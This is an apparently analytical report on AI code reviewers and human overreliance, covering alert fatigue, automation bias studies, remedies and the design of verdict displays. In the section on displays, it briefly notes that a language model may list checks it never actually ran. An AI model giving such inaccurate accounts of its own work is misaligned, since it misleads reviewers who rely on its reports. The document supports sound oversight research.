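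Comparing how often clinicians override different kinds of alert can also help explain why they do it. Ray and colleagues argue that fatigue is a more likely explanation when clinicians override all kinds at similar rates. If they wrongly dismiss mainly one kind, its design may make the danger look less serious than it is. Showing fewer of those alerts might then do little good and could hide real dangers.

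### A monitoring plan for an AI reviewer

To apply this definition, a team has to find out which comments were right. Suppose an AI reviewer makes 1,000 comments a month. Developers act on 400 of them at first, but six months later they act on only 300. The table gives two hypothetical explanations for the drop.

| | Baseline | Later: the tool is worse | Later: developers are less attentive |
|---|---|---|---|
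| Comments acted on | 400 | 300 | 300 |
| Real defects among them | 360 | 270 | 270 |
| Comments dismissed or unanswered | 600 | 700 | 700 |
| Real defects among them | 120 | 90 | 210 |
| Share of reported real defects acted on | 75% | 75% | 56% |

The acceptance rate falls from 40% to 30% in both cases, but only the second fits alert fatigue. The team can tell them apart by checking the comments that developers dismissed or left unanswered. A practical plan has five parts:

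1. Log each comment with its type, the version of the code, and the model and prompt that produced it. Record silence separately from rejection.
2. Measure a baseline over the first few months, and start a new one when the model or prompt changes.
3. Every quarter, audit one random sample of comments that developers dismissed or left unanswered and another of comments they acted on. The auditor should decide whether each defect was real before learning what the developer did, then check whether any repair worked.
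4. Audit a random sample of changes on which the tool made no comment, to estimate how many defects it misses.
5. Trace defects that reach users back to the change that introduced them. Record whether the tool missed the defect, the developer dismissed the warning, or the repair failed.

The audits need to be fairly large. In the table, the share of real defects among dismissed and unanswered comments rises from 20% to 30% when developers become less attentive. A team would need to check about 300 comments from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, which would take 50 hours per period at 10 minutes per comment. A small team could audit less often, or check only the kinds of comment that report serious defects.

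Defects in unflagged changes are harder to measure because they are rarer. If 2% of unflagged changes are defective, a sample of 100 will contain two on average, and finding none would still be consistent with a true rate of about 3%. Tracing the defects users report back to the changes that caused them helps, but it finds only the defects that somebody notices.

Fatigue may be the cause if the share of real defects that developers act on falls for most kinds of comment and stays low for two quarters. The team should first rule out other causes, such as a long run of tight deadlines, and then try showing fewer comments. If the share falls for only one kind of comment, the team should start by checking its wording. The team should also investigate a rising acceptance rate, because developers may have begun to follow comments without judging them.

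To estimate how many defects the tool prevents, a team can run it on every change but hide its comments on a random half, as the kidney alert trial did with patients. It can then compare how many changes in each half cause problems for users. The hidden comments also show how often developers make the suggested repair without being told. If the tool halved the share of changes that cause a problem, from 2% to 1%, the team would need about 2,300 changes in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The team should still show every warning about severe security holes, although the experiment then can't measure the effect of those warnings.

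## Keeping reviewers from relying too much on the tool

A rising acceptance rate can be a sign that reviewers rely too much on the tool. Overreliance leads them to accept wrong findings and to skip code where the tool reported nothing. A safeguard against one of these errors may not prevent the other.

Comments on one part of a change can also draw attention away from the rest. If the AI reviewer comments only on a variable name in line 12, the human reviewer may read line 12 closely, skim the rest and approve the change without noticing a bug in line 42 that causes a crash.

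Reviewers can check a wrong finding, but when the tool misses a defect, nothing on the screen prompts them to look. Skimming also seldom has visible consequences. At the strict setting in the earlier example, a reviewer who approved every unflagged change without reading it would be right 98% of the time, which makes the habit hard to break.

### An experiment with 29 developers

The most direct evidence on code review comes from *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024). They asked 28 working developers and one graduate student with industry experience to review small Java or Python programs. The researchers had planted 48 problems in them, such as faulty logic, duplicated code and documentation that did not match the code. About 70% of these problems made the code harder to maintain but not incorrect.

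The participants completed 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions. They started with no review, with a GPT-4 review they could edit, or with a complete list of the planted problems. The researchers had written this list but told participants that an AI tool had generated it.

| | No AI review | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in the review provided | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
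| Problems kept from it | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Problems in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted problems reported (median) | 50% | 50% | Usually 100% |
| Different lines that the 24 reviews commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Average confidence, out of 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

On average, reviewers kept 89% of the problems GPT-4 reported. (The averages in the table imply 81%, probably because reviewers cut a larger share from longer reviews.) The 89% figure doesn't measure how often they accepted wrong findings, because many of GPT-4's comments were presumably right.

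The evidence that reviewers stopped looking elsewhere is better, but not conclusive. GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average, and people working alone found about half. If the two had found problems independently, and people had searched just as hard with GPT-4's review in front of them, together they would have found about 71%, but they found 50%. Tufano and colleagues conclude that the AI review biased people's search. But GPT-4 may have found mostly easy problems that people would have noticed anyway, in which case its review would have added little.

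The lines that people commented on support the researchers' explanation. Each AI-assisted review covered about as many lines as an unaided one, but the people who had AI help tended to comment on the same lines as each other, the ones GPT-4 had pointed to. A second reviewer would therefore add less if both reviewers started from the same AI review.

GPT-4's review led people to report more problems, but the extra ones were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated the problems' severity from 1 to 3. The planted problems averaged 2.2. Among the other problems, those people found unaided averaged 1.8 and those GPT-4 reported averaged 1.6. GPT-4 missed a serious bug that made a number converter use base 8 for hexadecimal numbers, which are base 16.

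Neither kind of AI review saved time. The assisted reviews took longer on average, though the differences were not statistically significant. People had to read each comment, understand it and check it against the code.

### What a better model would change

Some of these results depend on GPT-4, which is now an old model. An automated reviewer built on Claude Opus 5 had the known bug among its first five findings in 72% of the CRBugBench cases described earlier. People who start from a review like that should report more high-severity defects than Tufano's participants did, even if they add nothing of their own. A different model or prompt could also change the minor comments and the length of the reviews.

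The results on time depend more on who is reading the review. The complete review missed none of the planted problems, but people took as long with it as with GPT-4's review because they could not know it was complete. A person can save time only by checking less, which makes any defect the tool misses more likely to get through. Tufano's participants were also using an unfamiliar tool in an experiment, and developers who have used a reliable one for a year may check less and finish sooner.

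The experiment had only 24 reviews in each condition, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm. Its authors call for replications, but no direct replication seems to have appeared. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey on reviewing AI-written pull requests, still lists controlled studies of automation bias as needed research.

### Why OpenAI's critic helped people

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports a seemingly opposite result. The researchers worked at OpenAI, where contractors assess ChatGPT's answers to help train the company's models. Some contractors reviewed short pieces of AI-written code alone. Others started with comments from CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that OpenAI had trained to find bugs, and could delete, edit or add to them.

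Other contractors then compared the reviews without knowing who or what wrote them. They judged the assisted reviews more comprehensive than the unaided ones, meaning less likely to omit a clear and severe problem. The assisted reviews also contained more nitpicks and invented bugs. Compared with CriticGPT's own reviews, they contained fewer invented bugs but were no more comprehensive.

The two studies differ mainly in how good the tool was relative to the person. CriticGPT caught substantially more inserted bugs than the contractors, who wrote fewer comments when working alone and sometimes did not know the Python libraries involved. In Tufano's experiment, GPT-4 found slightly fewer of the planted problems than the developers did. In both studies, the person and the tool together found about as many problems as the better of the two found alone. The OpenAI contractors often deleted CriticGPT's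 comments but less often added their own, so they improved its precision more than its recall.

The tasks at OpenAI were also easier to check. The code was usually short, with no other files to consult, and contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example. A reviewer of a real pull request may have to read code outside the change to find out what a function like `getUser` does.

McAleese and colleagues also used the critic to recheck ChatGPT training answers, most of them not code, that one person had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, contractors agreed in 24% of cases that it substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, a second person gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The critic had selected the answers in the first group, so its help in spotting problems does not fully explain the difference. The 24% figure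 also suggests that contractors did not simply accept whatever the critic reported.

### Approval rates for agents' pull requests

Overreliance may build up over months, which a short experiment cannot detect. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews from seven months of 2025 by 400 people on GitHub, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests written by coding agents such as Copilot and Devin.

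The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's record to 36.8% in the later half. Approval rates rose for 52% of reviewers and fell for 28%. The average number of inline comments per review fell from 1.01 in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth. The reviewers were judging AI-written code rather than following an AI reviewer's verdict, so the study is only indirect evidence of how people treat an "accept" from a tool.

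Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, meaning that people who have approved many sound changes inspect the next one less. The alternative explanation is that the code improved. All four main agents received updates during 2025, and the researchers did not measure code quality directly.

Their other evidence does not show whether reviewers became more lenient toward agents' code or the code improved. Approval rates for human-written pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers had not become more lenient about everything, but we would also expect this if only the agents' code had improved. The size of agents' pull requests stayed about the same, but a change can improve without getting shorter. Better code also needs fewer comments. People may also learn with practice which tasks to give an agent, which would improve the changes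 they review.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found a trend in the other direction, with the share of merged agent-written pull requests that had no human review falling from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the rate for human-written ones. Both trends could be real if more changes were reviewed but each review was less thorough. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that such trends can reverse with reasonable changes to the analysis, for example in whether the developer who ran the agent counts as an independent reviewer.

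Knowing that an AI wrote the code does not seem to make people careless at first. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking experiment, participants reviewed short Python files in which a label attributed some of the code to a fictional AI tool. They scrutinised the labelled code as closely as the rest and spent more time on it. The session was too short to show whether this would change after people had reviewed many such changes.

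To tell whether approvals rise because of habituation or because the code is better, researchers would need to trace later bugs back to the reviews that approved the faulty changes. If the defect rate among approved changes stays the same or falls while approvals rise, the extra trust is probably justified.

### Deliberately wrong advice in medicine

Medical researchers have tested for overreliance by giving doctors deliberately wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for assessing breast images. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

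| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more often than the right one when the suggestion was wrong. The gap between the columns, though, presumably reflects help from right suggestions as well as harm from wrong ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, partly because the system was simulated. The radiologists also had a reason to trust the eleventh suggestion, because the ten before it were correct.

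Experience may protect reviewers better against a tool's false alarms than against its misses. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms (bulging blood vessels). Inexperienced readers rated scans with no aneurysm as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 when an AI tool had wrongly marked something on those scans. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

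A British study measured both kinds of error among mammogram readers using a commercial AI tool. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026), ten readers examined mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with the tool. *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, gives the readers' median experience as 14 years. Their median detection rate for cancers the tool missed fell from 71% alone to 39% with the tool. They correctly cleared 21% of the healthy cases that the tool had wrongly flagged when reading alone, and 39% with the tool. The tool's missed cancers did more harm than its false alarms, although the study was small and included only 14 such cancers.

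The readers' eye movements changed surprisingly little. On cancers the tool had missed, they made 0.44 fixations per second with the tool and 0.47 without it, and their fixations were about 4% shorter with the tool. They may have seen many of the suspicious areas and decided they were harmless because the tool hadn't marked them. A developer could do the same with `getUser(id).email`, noticing that the value might be null but assuming the AI reviewer would have mentioned it if it mattered.

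Looking less at unmarked areas is not always a mistake. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* (2025) describes a Dutch-led study in which radiologists with AI support spent more time on the areas it flagged, spent less on the rest of the breast, and detected cancer more accurately overall. But reviewers can improve on average and still do worse on the cases the tool misses.

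Doctors also follow wrong advice from language models. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a randomised trial, first released in 2025, in which 44 physicians diagnosed six fictional patients. They could consult GPT-4o's suggestions, which contained deliberate errors for one group. About 70% consulted them, and the group offered flawed suggestions scored significantly lower.

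Less experienced doctors can benefit more from a model's help, but they are also less equipped to spot its mistakes. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) found that lists of possible diagnoses from a language model helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and that biased answers from the model greatly reduced the benefit. The same may apply to junior developers, who often have the least basis for disputing an AI reviewer's comment.

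Developers have an advantage over radiologists because they can often test a claim by running the code. This helps them catch a wrong finding, but not a defect that nobody has thought to test for.

### Remedies and what they cost

The remedies target different errors, and the evidence for most of them is indirect.

| Remedy | Main target | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own judgement first | Missed defects | Tufano and colleagues recommend it but did not test it | A second pass over the change |
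| Seeded defects | Missed defects | Researchers use them to measure detection | Preparation, review time and the risk of merging one |
| Rotation | Habituation | Yu and colleagues propose it but did not test it | Less familiar reviewers |
| Required reasons | Hasty decisions | They did not seem to help with hospital alerts | Writing time and empty answers |
| Training | Both errors | Trained physicians still followed wrong advice | 20 hours per person in one trial |
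| Ratings from other models | Wrong findings | A benefit in one randomised trial | Extra model runs |

**The tool hides its comments until the human reviewer has submitted theirs.** This keeps the AI review from steering where the reviewer looks, and lets its findings add to theirs. It is unclear how much time this takes. Reviewers at Ubisoft needed a median of 43 seconds per change to check AI comments, but AI-assisted reviews in Tufano's experiment took 14 minutes longer on average than unaided ones. Reviewers may also dislike the wait, since participants in Aðalsteinsson and colleagues' experiment generally preferred to see the AI review at the start. Those who know an AI review is coming may also put little effort into their own.

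Evidence from breast screening suggests that a loss of independence between reviewers does not always do measurable harm. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* examined the British service, in which two people read each mammogram. The readers agreed more often when the first was the more experienced, which suggests that second readers sometimes deferred to the first. The study found no adverse effect on the service's outcomes.

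**Seeded defects.** Someone plants a known bug in a change and records whether the human reviewer finds it. Testing whether the human relies on the AI reviewer's silence requires a bug that the AI misses. McAleese and colleagues produced such bugs by asking contractors to edit code and check that the AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. A team could delete the `userExists` check from a copy of a pull request, confirm that the AI reviewer does not comment, and send the copy for human review. The team would need an automatic block on merging the copy.

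Reviewing 20 changes with planted bugs at 42 minutes each would take 14 hours, not counting preparation. If reviewers found ten of the 20 bugs, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%, so the results are more useful for monitoring a whole team than for ranking its members. Telling reviewers in advance that some changes contain planted bugs is fairer and may keep them more alert, but the measured rate will then be higher than in ordinary work.

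Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers by limiting the share of agent-written changes that any one person reviews. If habituation is the problem, this should slow it. If approvals are rising because the code is better, rotation only replaces reviewers who know the project with reviewers who know it less well. It also would not stop different reviewers from focusing on the same lines of an AI review.

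They also propose a second inspection after one person approves many changes in a row. The number that triggers it should depend on how often approval is warranted. If 90% of changes deserve approval, a careful reviewer has a 12% chance of rightly approving any given 20 in a row.

**Required reasons.** Dratsch told RSNA, the society that publishes the journal *Radiology*, that feeling accountable for decisions can reduce automation bias. A team might therefore require reviewers to write a sentence explaining each approval. At a minute per sentence, 1,000 approvals would add about 17 hours of work. The evidence from hospitals is discouraging, because clinicians often chose an override reason without taking the action it described. Reviewers who haven't done the work would find it harder to give a reason that someone can verify, such as "I ran the receipt test with an id that does not exist",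 than to write "looks good".

**Training.** All 44 physicians in the GPT-4o trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and wrong advice still lowered their scores. The course may have reduced the effect, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. The same course would take a team of 50 developers 1,000 hours in total. A short session on defects that the team's own AI reviewer has missed would take much less time and give developers specific things to look for.

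**Ratings from other models.** *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested a warning display on 72 physicians with AI training. They assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice was deliberately wrong in three. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each piece of advice, a numerical rating and a traffic light based on the average judgement of three other models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

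The trial gives this remedy better evidence than the others have, but the researchers planted the errors. Other models may spot a planted error more easily than a natural one that misleads them all, such as the faulty condition in CRBugBench that every model approved. The trial also can't separate the effect of the accuracy figure from that of the traffic light. The next section covers explanations, another common proposal.

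A team does not have to apply the time-consuming remedies to every change. For changes to payments, access control or stored data, it could hide AI comments until the human review is complete, and show them immediately for the rest. It could also seed a few defects each quarter to help check whether people still notice what the AI reviewer misses.

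## Displaying an AI reviewer's verdict

An AI reviewer's verdict is a judgment on whether a whole pull request is fit to merge. An "accept" may appear on the page beside the green marks for a finished build and passing tests. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian et al., 2026) describes how teams came to treat automation as a co-reviewer that must sign off on a change. But unlike a passing test, which shows that certain code ran and gave the expected result, an AI reviewer's "accept" shows only that a language model judged the change acceptable.

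### How a verdict differs from a warning

A developer can check a warning about `getUser(id).email` by reading that line and the code that supplies its values. A rejection is nearly as easy to check, because one serious defect is enough to justify it. An approval is a claim that the change has no serious defects, so checking it fully requires reviewing the whole change, which is the work the approval was meant to save.

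The reviewer's instructions also affect what an approval covers. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Claude models had instructions to fail a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered. They could comment on security problems but not fail a patch for them, which someone who saw only "pass" would not know.

The study also shows that approvals can often be wrong on hard cases. All 55 of its faulty patches had passed a benchmark's tests, and the models approved 45% to 78% of them, depending on the model and its effort setting. The researchers count about one in six of the Django patches that pass those tests as faulty. At that rate, roughly 9% of approvals at the best setting would be for faulty patches. The true figure may be lower, because the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked for 32 of the 55 patches. Two of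 the three authors work for a company that makes a tool with an AI review gate.

### Verdicts with and without reasons

In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of displaying a verdict. They asked 34 people to accept or reject nine real pull requests from an open-source collection of Python algorithms. Each person saw three pull requests with each display:

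- **Verdict only:** "accept" or "reject", generated by GPT-4o.
- **Verdict with reasons:** the same, plus a list of 5 to 10 comments beside the code, averaging 320 words.
- **Reasons tied to code:** all of the above, plus highlighted fragments of code. Hovering over a fragment opened an explanation of how it had led to a comment and how that comment affected the verdict.

| | Verdict only | Verdict with reasons | Reasons tied to code |
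|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust, out of 5 | 3.41 | 3.77 | 3.99 |
| Decisions that agreed with the verdict | 66.67% | 89.22% | 77.45% |
| Average time per pull request | 164 seconds | 148 seconds | 166 seconds |
| Decisions with no specific reason given | 13 of 102 | 9 of 102 | 8 of 102 |

Only two differences between pairs of displays were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. People trusted the tool more when it showed reasons tied to code than when it showed only the verdict, and they agreed with it more often when it showed reasons than when it didn't. The drop in agreement from 89% to 77% could be due to chance.

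Gao and colleagues used only verdicts that matched the project's own decision on the pull request, so their experiment couldn't test whether participants would follow wrong verdicts.

This also complicates their explanation for the drop, which is that detailed reasons give people more to question. Some of the comments support that explanation. Everyone who expressed doubt about the AI's reasoning had seen reasons tied to code, and one participant accepted a change that the AI had recommended rejecting because the argument seemed to contradict the verdict. But anyone who disagreed with a verdict also disagreed with the project's own decision, so if people were scrutinising the verdicts more closely, doing so made their answers less accurate by the only measure available. Scrutiny could still improve accuracy in a test where some verdicts were wrong.

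The trust score also has a problem, because one of its seven statements is that the tool is very reliable and "I can count on it to be correct all the time". Participants agreed most with this statement when they saw reasons tied to code. No AI reviewer is always correct, so people who understood the tool well should have disagreed.

Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that a faulty shuffle paired some sets of pull requests with some displays more often than intended. They say they cannot rule out that the easier sets appeared more often with the plain list of reasons, which could account for part of the 89%.

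The study had no group without AI, so we don't know how often people would have matched the project's decisions unaided. Rejecting every change would have matched five of the nine decisions. The researchers recruited participants online, including 16 with a developer's job title, and no participant had to use or maintain the code they accepted. Each change was under 55 lines, so the results may not hold for large pull requests, where a reviewer has more reason to rely on the AI's verdict.

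### Why agreement is not accuracy

Suppose an AI reviewer gives 100 verdicts, of which 80 are right, and a team tries two displays.

| | Persuasive display | Informative display |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts followed | 80 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong verdicts followed | 20 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Agreement with the AI | 100% | 84% |
| Correct decisions | 80% | 88% |

The persuasive display gets more agreement and would probably get more trust too, but the informative one leads to better decisions because people catch 12 wrong verdicts while overruling four right ones. A test that contains only right verdicts would favour the persuasive display. Gao and colleagues suggest that a future study combine each level of explanation with both correct and flawed recommendations.

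*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment with wrong judgements about code. An assertion is a line of code that states what should be true of a result and raises an error if it isn't. In the study, 86 Python programmers saw short functions that they could assume were correct. Each function came with an assertion written by a language model, and the programmers judged whether the assertion described the function accurately.

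Programmers judged correct assertions accurately 74% of the time and incorrect ones 49% of the time, about the same as chance. They were equally confident in both cases, at roughly 4 out of 5. One incorrect assertion was for a function that returned the elements two lists had in common, without duplicates. The assertion looked sensible but raised an error whenever the first list contained a shared element twice.

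Some of the assertions came with a plain-English comment, but overall the comments did not help. Comments that misdescribed the assertion led to less accurate judgements than comments that described it exactly, and they raised confidence to 4.25, from 3.99 with no comment. An AI reviewer's approval is also a claim about what code does, and it usually comes with an explanation. If the same pattern holds, an inaccurate explanation could make human reviewers more likely to misjudge the code and more confident in their judgement.

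Studies outside programming also find that explanations can raise confidence without improving judgement. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered difficult questions alone, then saw an AI's answer, then saw its explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after seeing the answer and 48.8% after seeing the explanation, while their confidence rose. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues in which longer explanations made 301 people more confident in a language model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

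A team therefore shouldn't add explanations just to make a verdict more convincing. A useful explanation gives the reviewer something to check.

### What developers report and what they ask for

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* surveyed developers at one company about their problems with AI review. The paper does not name the company, but its authors worked at Microsoft and refer to the company as their own. The survey ran from late July to August 2026, and about 1,000 to 1,200 of its 2,590 respondents answered each of these questions. The table shows how many had each problem at least half the time.

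| Problem | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| AI comments missed some important issues | 54% |
| AI comments were too long or complex | 53% |
| They worried that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI | 46% |
| The author did not engage with AI comments | 45% |
| AI comments were nitpicks | 42% |
| AI comments were inaccurate | 35% |
| AI comments were difficult or slow to verify | 28% |

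Developers complained more often about what the AI missed than about what it got wrong, and limiting false warnings does not address missed issues. Developers could only count the missed issues they later learned about, so the problem may be more common than the 54% figure.

Of the respondents, 55% had used several passes or agents to improve precision, and the same share had added their team's expectations to the AI's instructions. Fewer had changed how the results were presented, with 26% telling the AI to adjust the length, tone or format of its comments and 10% setting up their own display. One interviewee's display showed him one comment at a time because he could not tolerate scrolling through 15 at once.

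The researchers found strategies that developers considered helpful for every major problem except overreliance. Developers can worry about overreliance and still value AI review, which 78% said had improved the quality of their reviews. The results include only 9% of the developers who received the survey, so people with strong opinions about AI may be overrepresented.

In a series of design workshops described in *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026), developers wanted help deciding where to look when reviewing large changes written by AI agents. The workshops involved JetBrains, which makes programming tools, and 17 practitioners, seven of whom returned for a second workshop. Participants sorted their difficulties into four groups and voted on which were dangerous, and trust received 12 of the 17 votes. One complaint was that an agent presents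 every part of its work with the same confidence, so a reviewer has to read all of it with equal care.

The researchers' proposals included a "judge", a language model that assesses each file and shows its verdicts as traffic lights for matters such as bugs and security. Red and yellow mark areas for closer inspection. They point out that the judge is as opaque as the agent it assesses, and say the interface should present its verdicts as probabilistic rather than authoritative.

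The red and yellow lights seem safer to me than the green ones because, if the judge is wrong, a reviewer who looks harder at a red area loses a little time, but one who skips a green area may miss a defect.

In the British mammogram study described earlier, readers did much worse on the cancers the tool had not marked. At the least, green should never cover code the judge did not examine. That code needs its own neutral colour.

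Afterwards, 43 practitioners watched a video of a prototype and rated it. Of these, 67% agreed that it would help them assess whether AI-written changes were trustworthy, and 52% expected this to take less effort than with their current tools. These are predictions from people who had not used the prototype, and 35% of the respondents had taken part in the workshops. The researchers had discarded 54 of the 97 responses because they appeared to come from language models.

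### When a percentage is calibrated

An obvious way to present a verdict as probabilistic is to add a percentage, such as "Accept, 95% confident". The percentage is calibrated if it matches how often verdicts with that percentage are correct. For example, about 95 of every 100 approvals labelled 95% should be correct.

To be useful, a percentage has to be calibrated on changes like the current one and vary with the risk of each change. If 5% of a team's changes are defective, a tool could label every change "95% likely to be sound" and be perfectly calibrated, but the label wouldn't help anyone decide which changes to read closely. It would also stop being calibrated if the team moved on to riskier work in which 20% of changes were defective.

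A language model can write "95% confident" without a track record to support the number. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) cites research in which models' confidence often failed to match whether their code worked, both when researchers calculated it from the model's word probabilities and when they asked the model to assess itself. Adjusting the confidence scores afterward can partly correct this. A team could group past verdicts by stated confidence and replace each number with the share of verdicts in that group that proved right. To have an 80% chance of noticing that only 90% of approvals labelled 95% were sound, the team would need to audit nearly 200 of them. It would have to start again when the model changed.

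The evidence on whether people make good use of confidence scores is mixed:

- *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study by Zhang and colleagues in which a model's confidence score helped people calibrate their trust.
- *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) summarises research in which such scores helped with trust but were not enough to improve joint decisions. In another study it describes, a model's stated and observed accuracy affected trust much more than the confidence attached to each prediction.
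- In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched their answers.
- In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were slightly more confident in their own decisions when the AI was more certain (about 5.9 against 5.6 out of 7). Explaining the uncertainty made no difference to their confidence.

People can learn to correct for a model that overstates its confidence. Participants in *Learning to Trust* (2026) used the AI's stated confidence to predict whether its answer was correct, and they improved with repetition. This would be harder for developers, because they may not find out for months, if ever, that an approved change was defective.

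Marking the uncertain parts of a change may be more useful than giving one number for the whole change. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) reports a study of 30 programmers working with AI-written code. Highlighting the parts that a programmer was most likely to edit helped them work faster and make more targeted edits.

### A display for the running example

Suppose a pull request adds receipts by email. Line 42 contains `getUser(id).email`, and the receipt page calls `userExists` before it reaches that line. The AI reviewer finds no reason to block the change. Its display might look like this:

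```text
AI REVIEW of version 3 (4 files, 86 changed lines)

VERDICT
No blocking defect found. A person must still approve this change.

An AI reviewer's verdict can show how many findings there are and whether they are blocking, followed by the evidence for each one and a way to check it. For example, a verdict might contain one non-blocking finding: line 42 would crash if `getUser(id)` returned null. The evidence is that `getUser` returns null for an unknown id (users file, line 88), but the receipt page calls `userExists(id)` first (line 17). Developers can check the finding by opening the receipt page with an id that does not exist, which no current test does.

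CHECKED
All 86 changed lines and the receipt page
31 existing tests, all passed

NOT CHECKED
The nightly job, which also calls this code
What happens if someone deletes the user after line 17 runs
Security (outside this reviewer's instructions)

PAST APPROVALS
The team audited 200 approvals by this model and prompt.
6 contained a serious defect (3%; plausible range 1% to 6%).
```

The verdict should read "no blocking defect found" rather than "approved", because the reviewer can't establish enough to justify approval. A second sentence should state that a human still needs to make the decision. The verdict should also include the version number of the reviewed code and disappear when the code changes, since a later edit can reintroduce a defect. The tool also needs a third verdict, such as "could not assess", for changes it lacks the information to judge.

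The finding includes evidence for and against the defect, with line numbers, so the reviewer can check the reasoning behind the approval. If line 17 turns out to check a different id, the approval no longer holds. There is some evidence that developers value material they can inspect themselves. In *Rasoi* (2026), 12 developers used diagrams of the structural changes a coding agent had made. Ten said the diagrams made them more confident in their own understanding of the system, but only two said they trusted the agent more. The study did not measure whether the developers found more defects.

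The "checked" list should come from the tool's logs of the files it opened and the tests it ran. If the language model writes the list from memory, the list may include checks that never happened. Even when the log is accurate, a model can open a file and still miss the defect in it.

The "Not checked" list is the part most directly aimed at overreliance. It shows the human reviewer where a lack of AI warnings is not evidence that the code is correct, such as in the nightly job, where a null could slip through. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites research by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which showing people where and why an AI might fail helped them decide when to rely on it, and helped more than general explanations of its reasoning did. The list should be short and specific to the change, because developers will probably stop reading it if the same ten disclaimers appear on every pull request.

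The record of past approvals replaces a confidence percentage. It is based on outcomes, and the research on stated and observed accuracy suggests that people pay attention to such figures. Auditing 200 approvals at 42 minutes each would take 140 hours, so a small team might need a year or more and should show the wider range in the meantime. The 3% is also probably too low, because auditors miss defects as well. For a rejection, the display should instead show how often past rejections were mistaken.

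Disagreeing with the verdict should take no more effort than agreeing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions. People were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. If developers can accept a verdict with one click but must fill in a form to overrule it, some will accept verdicts they doubt.

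No study has tested this display as a whole. A team could compare it with a bare verdict on old pull requests whose defects are already known, including some that the AI reviewer wrongly approved. The team would mainly measure how often people follow correct verdicts and overrule wrong ones. For important changes, the team could still hide the display until the human reviewer has finished.

### Which earlier findings carry over

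Most of the evidence on warnings predates AI verdicts. The table marks which design findings researchers have tested on AI verdicts, which plausibly apply because they depend on the same mechanism, and which are doubtful.

| Finding from earlier tools or hospitals | Status for AI verdicts | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Developers want to know why a tool objects | Tested | Reasons raised agreement in Gao and colleagues' experiment, but it included no wrong verdicts |
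| Evidence should appear beside the code it concerns | Tested, result unclear | Reasons tied to code did not differ reliably from a plain list in trust or agreement |
| Developers act on more warnings during review than on overnight reports | Plausible | The author still has the change in mind and can easily edit it |
| False alarms make people slower to act on true ones | Plausible | A mistaken rejection wastes time in the same way as a false warning |
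| Clinicians accept fewer reminders when many are repeats | Plausible | Most changes are sound, so reviewers will see "accept" again and again |
| Wrong advice misleads even experienced doctors | Plausible | Reviewers also make difficult judgements with a suggestion in view, though they can often run the code |
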